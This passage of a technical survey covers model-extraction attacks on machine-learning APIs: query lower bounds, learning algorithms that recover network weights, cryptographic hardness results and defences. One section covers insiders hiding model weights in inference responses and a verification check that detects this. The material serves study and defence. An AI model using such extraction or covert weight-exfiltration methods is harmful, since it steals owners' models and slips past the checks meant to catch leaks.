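The most serious problem with the analogy is that a model's answers have to be predictable, while a pseudorandom function's must not be. Customers pay for a model because its answers follow a pattern. For example, two nearly identical photographs of a lighthouse should both get the label "lighthouse". To tell an image classifier from a random function, an attacker can submit a photograph, change one pixel and submit it again. The classifier will almost certainly give the same label twice, while a random function with a thousand possible labels will do so one time in a thousand.

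The pattern in a ReLU network is even plainer when the answers are numerical. The network with two hidden neurons described at the start outputs 3x − 6 for inputs between 1 and 3, so it returns −1.5 for the input 1.5 and 1.5 for the input 2.5. The input 2 is halfway between them, so its output must be halfway between theirs, which is 0. A random function would return 0 there only by chance. The same test works on a network of any size, as long as the three inputs lie on one flat panel.

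Any useful network fails the pseudorandomness test after two or three queries, even if recovering its weights would take an astronomical number. A network that passed would be safe from extraction, because anyone who copied it could predict its answers. Such networks exist, since some networks can compute pseudorandom functions, but nobody would pay for their predictions. Every model that a company might sell fails the test, so it can't be used to identify which of them are easy to extract.

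In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) find a similar mismatch for a different secret, the text used to train a language model. Privacy researchers often measure whether an observer can tell that a model was trained on a particular passage. This depends on how much more likely the model is to produce the passage than a model that never saw it would be. Whether someone can extract the passage depends on how likely the model is to produce it. Suppose training raises the probability of a famous sentence from 50 to 60 per cent. An observer can hardly detect the change, yet anyone can get the sentence in a couple of attempts. If training raises the probability of an obscure sentence from one in a trillion to one in a million, that is a millionfold increase, but extraction still takes about a million attempts. Liu and colleagues prove that protection against detection doesn't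 imply protection against extraction, or the reverse.

They therefore define the protection directly. An API is (l, b)-inextractable if any attacker who can only send queries needs at least 2^b of them, on average, to make the model produce a protected sequence of l tokens. This bound covers the theft of text, not weights, but an owner of weights would want one of the same form, a minimum number of queries needed for the theft.

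### What the published definitions cover

Of the definitions discussed here, only the one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues can cover weight recovery. Their attacker knows a class of models, sends at most q queries to a server that holds one of them, and outputs a model from the class. The attack is an ε-extraction if, whichever model the server holds, the output's error is at most ε with probability at least γ. Whoever applies the definition chooses the error function in advance. In their example of a linear model, the error is the total difference between the true and recovered coefficients, and an attacker can reduce it to zero with one more query than the model has inputs. If the error is instead the fraction of inputs on which the two models disagree, the same definition covers copying the model's behaviour.

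For a ReLU network, an error function on weights would have to ignore the order and scale of the neurons, or no attacker could succeed. The definition also puts no limit on computing time, so a lower bound on q would hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Such a bound is stronger than most owners need and harder to prove. But the definition also connects extraction to a large body of theory on learning from membership queries, in which the learner chooses inputs and receives the function's values at them. Any algorithm that learns a class of functions this way is also an extraction attack on that class.

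Later definitions mostly concern the model's behaviour. In Zhou and colleagues' definition, the attacker wins if the copy's accuracy on a task comes within a set margin of the original's, and they state that exact recovery of the weights is not the goal. Wang and colleagues measure the expected distance between the functions computed by the copy and the original.

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) defines a "knowledge extraction game" in which the attacker starts with its own language model and trains it on the answers to a budget of B queries. The attacker's advantage is the improvement in that model's performance on a set of tasks, and the attacker wins if it exceeds a threshold. The definition includes a "security parameter", but it only sets B, so the owner has no parameter to raise to make extraction harder.

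Their defence tries to waste the attacker's query budget. When a user's queries look like extraction, the API adds mentions of true but useless facts, such as obsolete medical theories, in the hope that the attacker will ask about them next. In a test with 500 queries about medicine, the defence reduced the copy's agreement with GPT-4.1 on exam questions from 62.3 to 54.1 per cent, and did not affect ordinary users. But the attacker in the game knows nothing about the defence, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle, and always asks where its own model's uncertainty is highest. Dai and Dong also tested the defence on attackers who knew of it and tried to evade it, and it kept some effect against all of them. It had almost no effect on attackers who fixed their questions in advance. The paper's theorem covers only attackers who follow the uncertainty rule. It gives a minimum for the share of the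 budget that such an attacker will waste, assuming that the attacker's model is at least as uncertain about the useless facts as about the useful ones. It does not bound the improvement in the copy or the recovery of weights.

*Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (Hasan, 2026) comes closest to the language of cryptography. A challenger secretly picks either an original model (the teacher) or a copy trained on its answers (the student). A tester sends up to q prompts, computes for time t and guesses which model answered. The student is (ε, q, t, A)-indistinguishable from the teacher if no tester in a class A has an advantage above ε on a stated distribution of prompts. Hasan defines the advantage as the probability of a correct guess minus one half, so its maximum is 0.5. The advantage in the cipher game runs up to 1, so Hasan's figures must be doubled for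 comparison.

This game reverses the roles, because the tester tries to detect the copy and the person who made it is not a player. A small advantage means the copying went well, which is a bad result for an owner who wanted to prevent it. The budget q counts only the tester's prompts, not the queries the copier used to train the student.

In the main experiment, the teacher was a Qwen language model with 3 billion weights and the student was one with 0.5 billion. Hasan trained the student on the teacher's answers to 4,000 prompts. A third model, from the Llama family, was then given pairs of answers to new prompts and had to pick the teacher's. Hasan presented each pair in both orders and kept only the pairs on which the Llama model chose the same answer both times. Before the student's training, the Llama model was right on 65.8 per cent of these pairs, an advantage of 0.158. Afterwards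 it was right on 58.1 per cent, an advantage of 0.081.

The filter makes both figures look larger. Hasan dropped 36 per cent of the pairs before training and 47 per cent after. The judge changed its choice on each dropped pair when the order changed, so it was right in exactly one of two tries. Including those pairs lowers the advantage from about 0.10 to about 0.04.

Other tests gave different results for the same models. A small classifier called DistilBERT, trained to recognize the student's answers, had an advantage of 0.278 before distillation and 0.098 after. Hasan repeated the experiment with a teacher and student from the Llama family. A classifier called RoBERTa did no better than chance at recognizing the distilled student, but DistilBERT was still right 54.5 per cent of the time. Someone who used only RoBERTa would have concluded that the copy was perfect. The definition refers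 to the best tester in the class, and an experiment can try only a few, so every measured advantage is a lower bound on the best tester's advantage. Hasan acknowledges that stronger testers, including human experts, might find differences that these missed.

The measurements therefore show what particular tests can detect in a copy's behaviour, not whether anyone has recovered the weights. The Qwen student has a sixth as many weights as its teacher, so the two models could not have the same weights even if no tester could tell them apart.

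## What is the smallest number of queries that could suffice?

An attacker can learn only a limited number of bits from each API answer. Dividing the number of bits in a network's weights by that limit gives a lower bound on the number of queries needed to extract the weights, whatever the attacker's method or computing power. Learning theorists have proved upper bounds by showing that certain attackers succeed with a given number of queries. The smallest number that suffices lies between the two bounds.

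### Counting the possible answers

Suppose each answer takes one of A possible values. The attacker chooses the first query before seeing any answers, and each later query depends only on the answers so far, so after q queries the attacker has seen one of at most A^q sequences of answers, called transcripts. Each transcript leads the attacker to name one set of weights, so the attacker can name at most A^q different sets. If the true weights are not among them, the attacker fails. Making random choices doesn't avoid this limit, because a randomized method picks at random from methods that all obey it.

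The chance that the true weights are among the A^q sets depends on how predictable they were to begin with. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2008), in *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making keys from fingerprints and other imperfect secrets, measure this by min-entropy. If the single likeliest value of a secret has probability p, its min-entropy is H = −log₂ p. No set of weights then has a probability above 2^-H, so

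Pr[the attacker names the exact weights] ≤ A^q · 2^-H.

Dodis and colleagues prove a more general version, in which an observation with at most 2^λ possible values lowers the min-entropy by at most λ bits on average. A single lucky answer can reveal much more. If only one candidate in a million would return "yes" to some query, a "yes" removes about 20 bits, but the attacker will almost never get it.

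Min-entropy depends only on the probability of the best guess, because average uncertainty can be badly misleading. An owner might toss a coin to decide whether to deploy a well-known public model unchanged or one with six million random bits in its weights. The average uncertainty (Shannon's entropy) is about three million bits, yet an attacker who guesses the public model is right half the time without making any queries. The min-entropy is one bit, which correctly reflects that one-in-two chance.

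The toy cipher on the numbers 0 to 3 has eight equally likely keys, so H is 3, and each answer has four possible values. Under the counting bound, one query gives at most a 4/8 chance of identifying the key. Querying 0 achieves this, because each possible output leaves two keys. Two queries have 16 possible transcripts, more than enough for eight keys, and the outputs for 0 and 1 identify the key. The outputs for 0 and 2 don't, because they are always opposite, so the second adds no information. The counting bound assumes that every answer is as informative as possible.

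The larger of the two networks that Carlini and colleagues attacked has 100,480 weights. If each weight consists of 64 random bits, the total is 6,430,720 bits. The table shows the minimum number of queries at which the bound allows guaranteed success, and how long those queries take at 60 a minute.

| What the API returns | Possible values | Bits per answer | Minimum queries | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
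| A 64-bit number | 2^64 | 64 | 100,480 | 1.2 |
| A score from 0 to 1 with two decimals | 101 | 6.66 | 966,000 | 11 |
| One of ten labels | 10 | 3.32 | 1.94 million | 22 |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 6.43 million | 74 |

For comparison, the published attack on this network used about three million queries with 64-bit answers, some 30 times the minimum.

Each missing query divides the attacker's best chance of success by A. With ten possible labels, an attacker who is ten queries short has at most one chance in ten billion. The minimum rises slowly as answers get coarser, because it depends on the logarithm of A. Rounding to two decimals eliminates almost all of the 2^64 possible values but raises the minimum less than tenfold, and yes-or-no answers raise it only 64-fold. Coarse answers may hamper a particular attack far more, but a counting argument is not enough to show this.

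Auditors can use the same arithmetic. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) examines how much an auditor learns about which model a company has by querying it to check its fairness. It measures the auditor's uncertainty as the base-2 logarithm of the number of candidate models, which equals the min-entropy if all are equally likely. In one example, the audit removes about 5.64 bits of uncertainty, leaving roughly one candidate in fifty.

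### Why the true minimum may be lower

The table assumes 6.4 million random bits, but trained weights are far from random. A training program usually generates its random starting weights from a short number called the seed. Suppose the seed has 64 bits and an attacker knows the program, the data and the hardware well enough to repeat the training run exactly. The finished weights then have a min-entropy of at most 64 bits, however large the network is, and the bound cannot rule out success after a single 64-bit answer.

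To exploit this, the attacker might have to train 2^64 networks, which nobody can do. Counting ignores computing time, so it also reveals little about the security of ciphers. A couple of answers determine an AES-128 key, and only the computation needed to find the key protects the cipher. A network could in principle be protected in the same way, but counting can't prove that it is.

An attacker also needs fewer bits than the owner stores, because many sets of weights compute the same function. For the network in the table, this saves at most about 0.14 per cent of the total. The 128 hidden neurons can be in any order, which saves about 716 bits, and each can be rescaled freely, which saves at most 64 bits per neuron.

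A tolerance for error saves far more. The attacker hands over one copy for each transcript, and no single copy wins the extraction game with a probability above p₀, the best chance of winning without queries. The bound therefore becomes

Pr[the attacker wins] ≤ A^q · p₀.

If 8 correct bits per weight were enough, p₀ would be about 2^-803,840, and the minimum with ten labels would fall from 1.94 million queries to about 242,000. For the bank's fraud model, which an attacker can match without any queries, p₀ is 1 and the minimum is zero. An attacker may also need far fewer bits of a large language model than its owner stores. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that the weights of these models can be compressed much further than usual if the recipient accepts slow decompression and some retraining.

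Counting gives its strongest guarantees against an insider, who already has the weights and only needs to get them out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the server that runs a language model and tries to send out the weights through the model's responses to customers. In the proposed defence, a separate trusted machine recomputes a random sample of responses and flags any that the model would not have produced. Once the random seed is known, the model's output is almost fully determined, varying only through small differences in how hardware rounds numbers. If the check would accept at most M different responses, the insider's chance of conveying n random bits exceeds that of a blind guess by at most (M − 1)/2^n, which is the counting bound with M in place of A^q. In tests on a model with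 30 billion weights, the check left less than 0.5 per cent of the responses' capacity available for leaking. At that rate, an insider who could otherwise send out a terabyte of weights in a day would need more than 200 days. The guarantee assumes that the insider has no other channel, cannot predict which responses the machine will check, and cannot tamper with the machine or its logs. It does not protect against a customer who works out the weights from the model's genuine responses, since those pass the check.

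### Linear classifiers from labels alone

When the attacker is a customer, the upper bounds are often more informative. The simplest ones are for linear classifiers, which multiply each of d inputs by a weight, add the results and output "yes" if the sum is positive. An attacker who sees only the labels, not the exact sums, can't solve for the weights directly and has to close in on the boundary between "yes" and "no".

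When a model has one input, each query can halve the range where its boundary might lie. Ten queries can find a boundary among a thousand possible positions, whereas someone who sees only random examples needs about a thousand. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use a similar method for models with many inputs. In practice, it needs about 2d · log(1/ε) queries, where d is the number of inputs and ε is the distance between the true and recovered weights after scaling both to length one. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore adds only the same fixed number of queries.

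In a test on a handwritten-digit classifier with 64 inputs, the attack took 900 queries to reduce ε to one ten-thousandth, which would have cost nine cents at Amazon's prices. The counting bound leaves little room for improvement. Only the direction of the 64 weights matters, so the attacker has to find 63 independent numbers, each to about one part in ten thousand. That takes about 840 bits, and each yes-or-no label carries at most one, so the attacker needs at least about 840 queries.

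An owner might think of protecting the classifier by giving wrong labels at random. Suppose each answer is wrong with probability ρ, which is less than one half, and the API decides this afresh every time. An attacker can then repeat each query and go with the majority. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this turns any attack that needs q correct labels into one that needs

8/(1 − 2ρ)² · q · ln(q/α)

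noisy ones, where α is the additional chance of failure. If 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, the first factor is 200. With α at one per cent, the 900 queries become about two million. A method designed for noisy labels did much better and needed only 36,546 queries, or $3.65. This is again close to the theoretical limit, because a label that is wrong 40 per cent of the time carries only about 0.029 bits, and 840 bits would take about 29,000 such labels. The owner would have made the service useless to honest customers in order to cost the attacker less than four dollars.

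The theorem requires errors to be independent from one repetition to the next, so it doesn't apply to an API that always gives the same wrong answer to the same input. It also requires the correct label to be more likely than the wrong one by some fixed margin at every input. One published defence violates this second condition by drawing a slightly different classifier for each query, which makes the two labels almost equally likely near the boundary and hardly affects answers elsewhere. In tests by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, the most efficient attacks failed against this defence, but a more ordinary learning method still recovered the classifier. The researchers could not readily extend the theorem to APIs that return numbers instead of labels.

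### When one answer contains an explanation

Some services explain their decisions, and an explanation can reveal much more about the model than a label does. For example, a bank that refuses a loan might tell the applicant the smallest change that would have led to approval, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one such explanation can reveal the whole boundary of a linear classifier.

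This works because the shortest line from a point to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. Suppose an applicant has the values (3, 3) on two inputs, and the nearest point on the boundary is (5, 5). The boundary must pass through (5, 5) at right angles to the line between the two points, so it contains exactly the points whose values add up to 10. The same reasoning applies with 64 inputs. The attacker also needs at most one ordinary query to learn which side of the boundary means "yes".

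The result depends on how the bank measures the size of a change. It holds for ordinary straight-line distance and any other smooth measure. If the bank instead adds up the changes to the separate inputs, or counts only the largest of them, many different boundaries can have the same nearest point. The attacker then needs p + 1 explanations for p inputs. Otto and colleagues also consider robust explanations, which remain valid if the applicant's values later shift a little. These double the number of queries, because the attacker must pair each explanation with an ordinary query.

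These query counts assume that the explanations are exact, that each gives the nearest possible change, and that the inputs can take any real value, so the theorem doesn't cover a bank that rounds its suggestions to the nearest hundred dollars. For robust explanations, the attacker must also know how large a shift they allow for. The query counts are still consistent with the counting bound, because one exact explanation for a classifier with 64 inputs contains 64 numbers, about as much information as the classifier itself.

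The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes another way to define the minimum for attacks of this type, as the fewest queries that would suffice for someone who already knew the model. Subtracting this minimum from the attacker's query count gives the number of extra queries the attacker makes because they don't know in advance which ones to choose.

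### Networks with one or two hidden layers

Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, prove that an attacker who can choose any input and see the network's exact output can efficiently copy any ReLU network with one hidden layer. The number of queries and the computing time grow only polynomially with the number of inputs, the number of neurons, the size of the weights and biases, and 1/ε, where ε is the average squared difference between the outputs of the copy and the original on inputs drawn from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. Earlier theorems suggest that nobody can do as well from random examples, so being able to choose the inputs seems to matter.

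A provider can't turn this theorem into a query limit, because it doesn't include the polynomial's growth rate. A network with 784 inputs would require about 480 million queries if the number of queries were the cube of the number of inputs, and about 300 trillion if it were the fifth power.

The copy also doesn't need to have the same weights as the original. Two neurons may be so similar that an attacker can't tell them apart with any reasonable number of queries, and several such neurons may almost cancel one another out. Chen and colleagues show that a group of similar neurons behaves almost like one or two neurons, or like a linear function, so the attacker can replace the group with something simpler without much error.

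Three neurons can combine to output zero everywhere except for one narrow peak. If the peak could be in any of a million places, its position takes only about 20 bits to specify. That fits in one 64-bit answer, so the counting bound can't rule out an attacker who finds the peak with a single query. But every query that misses the peak returns zero, so an attacker needs about half a million queries on average. The counting bound is therefore too low by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The example also shows why the number of queries grows with 1/ε, whereas for linear classifiers it grows only with log(1/ε). A narrow peak adds little to the average error, so an attacker can ignore it when the tolerance ε is loose, but must search for narrower peaks as ε shrinks.

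Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, rule out such troublesome networks by assumption and get a stronger result in return. Their copy matches the original exactly at every input, and the attacker doesn't need to know the number of neurons in advance. For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h neurons, the number of queries is at most proportional to

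d · h + h · log(1/s),

where s measures how well separated the neurons' activation boundaries are. With 784 inputs and 128 neurons, d · h is 100,352, which is almost exactly the number of weights. So if the answers are exact and the neurons reasonably well separated, the cost grows no faster than the number of weights. Counting shows that it could hardly grow more slowly if each answer is about as long as one weight.

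The separation requirement excludes almost no networks in exact arithmetic, but it can be demanding for a real API. If the weights come from a continuous distribution, the probability that a network violates it altogether is zero. Adding a random number no larger than 2^-d to each weight, where d is the number of inputs, almost always produces enough separation for the proof. But with 784 inputs, 2^-784 is far too small to alter an ordinary weight stored in 64 bits, and an attacker would need answers with more than 200 decimal places to tell apart two neurons that differ by so little. Daniely and Granot also warn that pruning, in which an owner deletes unimportant weights after training, may violate the requirement.

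They count the output as a layer, so the "three-layer" network in their title has two hidden layers. They also prove that such networks can be recovered exactly with polynomially many queries, under two further assumptions. The first hidden layer can't have more neurons than the network has inputs, and any change in that layer's outputs must affect the final answer. The second assumption holds for most networks whose second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first. For a first layer of 128 neurons, that means a second layer of at least 448. Many networks become narrower towards the output, and the theorem doesn't show that most of these meet the second assumption.

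For one hidden layer, the proof also avoids searching through all combinations of signs, the step that makes the basic 2020 attack so slow on wide layers. Reversing a neuron's sign changes its output only by a linear function, so the attacker can leave the signs undetermined and correct the result with a single linear term. Daniely and Granot nevertheless call their work mostly theoretical. Networks used in practice are usually deeper, and an API that returns a limited number of digits may not be precise enough for the reconstruction, especially when s is very small. Daniely and Granot leave both problems to future work.

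## Can a network be proved hard to extract?

Extending the methods for one and two hidden layers to every deeper network would break some widely trusted cryptography. To prove this, researchers build a network that computes a function cryptographers believe no efficient attacker can predict. Anyone who could copy that network from its answers could predict the function. Leslie Valiant made this argument about logic circuits in 1984. Later researchers extended it to shallower circuits, neural networks, and attackers who send real numbers instead of bits.

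### From a good copy to a broken cipher

A pseudorandom function is one whose outputs no efficient attacker can tell from random ones. Consider one that maps 128 input bits to one output bit under a secret key. If an efficient learner could query this function and then predict its output at a new random input correctly 60 per cent of the time, anyone with that learner could tell, more often than by guessing, whether a computer was running the keyed function or a truly random one. They would let the learner query the computer, record its prediction for a new random input, and then compare that prediction with the computer's output.

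If the computer is running the keyed function, the prediction is right 60 per cent of the time. If it is running a random function, the output at an unqueried input is a coin toss, so any learner's prediction is right half the time. Guessing that the function is keyed whenever the prediction is right therefore gives an advantage of 0.1, far more than any efficient attacker can achieve against a pseudorandom function. The learner might already have queried the new input, but after 2^40 queries the chance of this is only 2^-88.

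If a network computes a pseudorandom function, no efficient learner can copy it from its answers to queries. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form, in which an efficient learner can't achieve even a success rate slightly above one half. The argument doesn't depend on how the copy works internally, so it covers distillation as well as the recovery of weights. Like the security of AES, it holds only if the attacker's computing time is limited. The answers soon determine the key, but an efficient attacker can't compute it from them, however many it has time to collect.

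### Circuits as shallow as a network

The argument applies to neural networks only if some of them compute pseudorandom functions. Valiant's circuits could have any number of layers. Theorists then turned to threshold circuits, which have a fixed number of layers and whose gates output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, describe these circuits as a simplified form of neural network, and a ReLU network can reproduce such a gate exactly. If s is the sum of three bits, then

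max(0, s − 1) − max(0, s − 2)

is 0 when s is 0 or 1, and 1 when s is 2 or 3, which is a majority vote. Replacing every gate in this way turns a threshold circuit with L layers into a ReLU network with L hidden layers, whose size is still polynomial in the number of inputs.

Kearns and Valiant proved that learning threshold circuits from given examples is at least as hard as factoring certain large numbers. But an attacker on an API can choose inputs, and this sometimes makes a hard problem easy. For example, learning finite automata, simple machines that read their input one symbol at a time, is also as hard as factoring when the learner has only given examples. A learner that can also choose inputs, by making membership queries, can learn them efficiently.

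Angluin and Kharitonov (1991), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, showed that membership queries don't make threshold circuits efficiently learnable. Their argument uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. If the function to learn is decryption, a membership query is a request to decrypt a text of the attacker's choice. Cryptographers had recently designed schemes that stay secure even when the attacker can make such requests, and threshold circuits of constant depth can perform the decryption. An efficient learner for those circuits would therefore break the schemes. The theorem holds if any one of three problems is infeasible: factoring, inverting the RSA encryption function, or recognizing which numbers are squares in modular arithmetic.

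The inputs in this theorem are bits, and the learner has to succeed on encrypted messages. Kharitonov (1993), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning*, objected that such test inputs are unnatural and proved a version for uniformly random bits. His proof uses a generator that starts with a secret number and repeatedly squares it, keeping the remainder after division by N each time. It outputs the last binary digit of each number in the sequence. N is the product of two primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. With N = 19 × 23 = 437 and a start at 256, the first six numbers are 256, 423, 196, 397, 289 and 54, so the bits are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, telling these bits from coin tosses is as hard as factoring N. The function to learn takes a position in the sequence and returns the bit there.

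An owner could not pick one of Kharitonov's functions and be safe from every efficient attacker. A learner can ask about any position in the sequence, but the security proof covers only an unbroken run of bits from the start, not bits scattered across an astronomically long sequence. Kharitonov's functions therefore repeat one run over and over. For any given efficient learner, some of these functions have a run too long for it to read, and it provably fails on them. A slower learner, whose running time is still polynomial, can read the whole run, memorize it, and so learn those functions.

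Naor and Reingold, in *Number-Theoretic Constructions of Efficient Pseudo-Random Functions*, closed this gap with true pseudorandom functions that threshold circuits of constant depth can compute. A single random key now gives a function that resists all efficient learners at once. The functions are secure if factoring is hard, or if the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption holds. This assumption states that, for a known number g in suitable modular arithmetic, someone who sees g^a and g^b but not the exponents can't tell g^(ab) from a random power of g. The circuits are enormous, so they are mainly useful for proving that circuits this shallow can compute unpredictable functions.

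Majority votes seem to be essential here. Kharitonov cites an algorithm by Linial, Mansour and Nisan that uses uniformly random inputs to learn constant-depth circuits containing only AND, OR and NOT gates. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows like n raised to some power of log n, faster than any polynomial but much slower than 2^n. For n = 1,024, n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, while 2^n is 2^1024.

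### Attackers who send fractions

A network accepts real numbers, but none of these theorems covers an attacker who sends 0.4 where the designer expected a bit. Chen and colleagues proved hardness even against an attacker who may query the network at any real-valued input and receive the exact output, as in the published extraction attacks.

They use a construction that Daniely and Vardi had devised for learning from random examples. It adds a stage at the front of the network that turns positive inputs into 1 and negative inputs into 0. The graph of a ReLU network can't jump, so inputs in a narrow band around zero come out as something in between. A separate part of the network computes a penalty large enough to force the output to zero whenever any input lies in this band. The output is

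max(0, F(bits) − penalty),

where F is the pseudorandom function. Suppose the band runs from −0.01 to 0.01 and the penalty fades to nothing by ±0.02. The input (0.7, −2.3) then returns exactly F(1, 0), and the input (0.7, 0.004) returns 0 whatever the key is. At (0.7, 0.015) the attacker gets F(1, 1) minus a penalty that anyone can calculate, cut off at zero. So a real-valued query never gives the attacker more than a query in bits would have given.

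The construction adds two hidden layers to the network for F. The shallowest pseudorandom functions based on a widely believed assumption, Diffie–Hellman, need threshold circuits with four layers, so the hardness result applies to networks with six or more hidden layers. No efficient learner can always copy such a network with an average squared error of 1/16 or less on Gaussian inputs. A copy that outputs ½ for every input has an error of about 1/4, so the theorem rules out even fairly crude copies.

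By contrast, the 2021 theorem gives an efficient method for every network with one hidden layer, and Daniely and Granot's method handles many networks with two. No one yet knows whether a single method could copy all networks with between two and five hidden layers. Chen and colleagues think a full answer would probably have to settle how shallow a circuit for a pseudorandom function can be, a question complexity theorists have worked on for decades. Their theorem is also asymptotic, so it doesn't give a number of queries for a network of a particular size, such as one with 784 inputs.

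### Where rounding makes a function hard to learn

Chen and colleagues also prove a hardness result for networks with only two hidden layers, but against a weaker attacker, who sees the network's outputs on random inputs and can't choose any. It assumes that a problem called learning with rounding is hard. The secret w is a list of n whole numbers from 0 to q − 1, and each example x is a random list of the same kind. The function multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, keeps the remainder after division by q, and rounds it to one of p coarser steps:

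f(x) = (1/p) · round( (p/q) · (w · x mod q) ).

The assumption is that no efficient algorithm can tell these outputs from random ones.

Suppose q is 100, p is 10 and the secret is (37, 82). For the example (5, 9), the total is 185 + 738 = 923, the remainder is 23, and the rounded output is 0.2. Someone who sees the example and the 0.2 learns that the total was close to 20, or 120, or 220, and so on up to 1,320.

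The problem is hard only because rounding and wrap-around occur together. Without the rounding, each example would be an exact equation in remainders, and elimination, the school method for simultaneous equations, solves those quickly. If the output were rounded but did not wrap around, the attacker could see that the total was about 920. Ordinary statistical fitting could then recover the secret from enough such examples, because the rounding errors are small and average out. *NoMod* (2025), which describes an attack on a related problem, identifies the wrap-around as the main technical barrier to using machine learning here, because it destroys the linear relationship that regression could exploit. Rounding an API's scores does not create this kind of hardness, because a score rounded to 0.98 is still close to the true score.

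An attacker who can choose x doesn't have this difficulty. In the example, the input (1, 0) returns 0.4, so the first secret number is between 35 and 44. The input (10, 0) returns 0.7, so the number's last digit is 7 and the number is 37. The result for two hidden layers therefore doesn't carry over to an ordinary API, whose customers choose their own inputs. It also rules out only fairly accurate copies, whose error shrinks as the network grows.

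A related problem, learning with errors, adds a small random error to each total instead of rounding it. Cryptographers have good evidence that it is hard, because solving it would also solve the worst cases of certain problems about lattices, the regular grids of points on which HAWK's security depended. They have weaker evidence for the form of learning with rounding that Chen and colleagues need. A ReLU network has to build the wrap-around out of kinks, one set for each time the total passes a multiple of q, which takes up to about q²n neurons, so q must not grow too fast. With q limited this way, cryptographers can derive the hardness of learning with rounding from that of learning with errors only if they also limit the number of examples in advance, whereas a learner may collect any polynomial number. Newton and Richelson, in *A Lower Bound for Proving Hardness of Learning with Rounding*,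 explain that the only known method of derivation works only when the random errors are small compared with the rounding. The assumption that learning with rounding is hard is still plausible, and several proposals for quantum-resistant encryption rely on it or a close variant.

One of Chen and colleagues' bounds needs no assumption. It shows that a learner that sees only slightly inaccurate averages over many examples, never an individual example, cannot efficiently learn every network with two hidden layers. Such learners include a noisy version of gradient descent, the usual way of training networks. One of the two proofs hides a parity function in the network. This function reports whether the number of ones in a secret selection of the bits is odd or even. Chen and colleagues point out that a learner that sees individual examples can find the selection by elimination. An attacker using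 an API sees individual answers, so this bound offers the network's owner no security.

Networks with a single hidden layer can be hard to learn from examples if the outputs are noisy. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for a small amount of Gaussian noise, assuming that a continuous version of learning with errors is hard. The learner also can't choose the inputs in this setting.

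### The lattice results of November 2026

Several of these theorems rest on lattice problems, so an attack on lattices could undermine them. Anthropic published one in November 2026, and a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer and applies to structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient. It takes quasi-polynomial time on these lattices if the rank, the number of structured components, is fixed. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who notes that the running time also grows exponentially with a power of the rank.

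The attack doesn't apply to the assumptions that Chen and colleagues use. Their version of learning with rounding is based on unstructured lattices, because the secret numbers are independent and the examples have no algebraic pattern. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and CIRG judges that other results in the same collection strengthen the case that these lattices are secure. CIRG also mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time, but these also target structured lattices.

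The attack is more relevant to a theorem about quantum learners. *Quantum hardness of learning shallow classical circuits* (Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram, 2019) gives a hardness result for learning constant-depth threshold circuits with a quantum computer. The result assumes that Ring-LWE, a structured form of learning with errors, is hard, and Anthropic's algorithm solves some versions of Ring-LWE. The algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which is longer than polynomial time, so it doesn't refute the assumption that no polynomial-time attack exists, but it makes that assumption much less certain. The theorems based on factoring or Diffie–Hellman give no protection against a quantum attacker, because a large quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently.

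### AES as a network

In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly by writing AES as a ReLU network and attacking it. They had to construct the network by hand. According to Shamir's lecture slides on the work, researchers have tried several times to train a network to compute AES and have always failed. The trained network memorizes its training examples but can't encrypt anything new, because a good cipher has no simple patterns to learn.

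The natural way to build a network that computes AES uses neurons that each output 1 for one combination of bits and 0 for every other. For example, max(0, x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) is 1 when the three bits are 1, 0, 1, and 0 for the other seven combinations. Sums of such neurons can reproduce each small step of AES. The step that replaces one byte with another takes 1,024 neurons. The finished network matches AES on every input made of bits.

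An attacker who sends only bits must therefore break AES itself, but one who sends real numbers can break the network easily. Gerault and colleagues recovered the key of the full ten-round AES-128 in every trial, in time proportional to the key's length. The attack works because the network also produces outputs for inputs other than 0 and 1, where AES is undefined, and the way those outputs change depends on the key. Shamir gives the simpler example of a single neuron that outputs 1 for just one secret combination of n bits. Finding the combination takes on the order of 2^n queries in bits, because nearly every answer is zero, but only n real-valued queries. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues had considered only networks whose inputs are zeros and ones. Shamir grants that their work is technically correct but says that it missed the interesting part of the problem.

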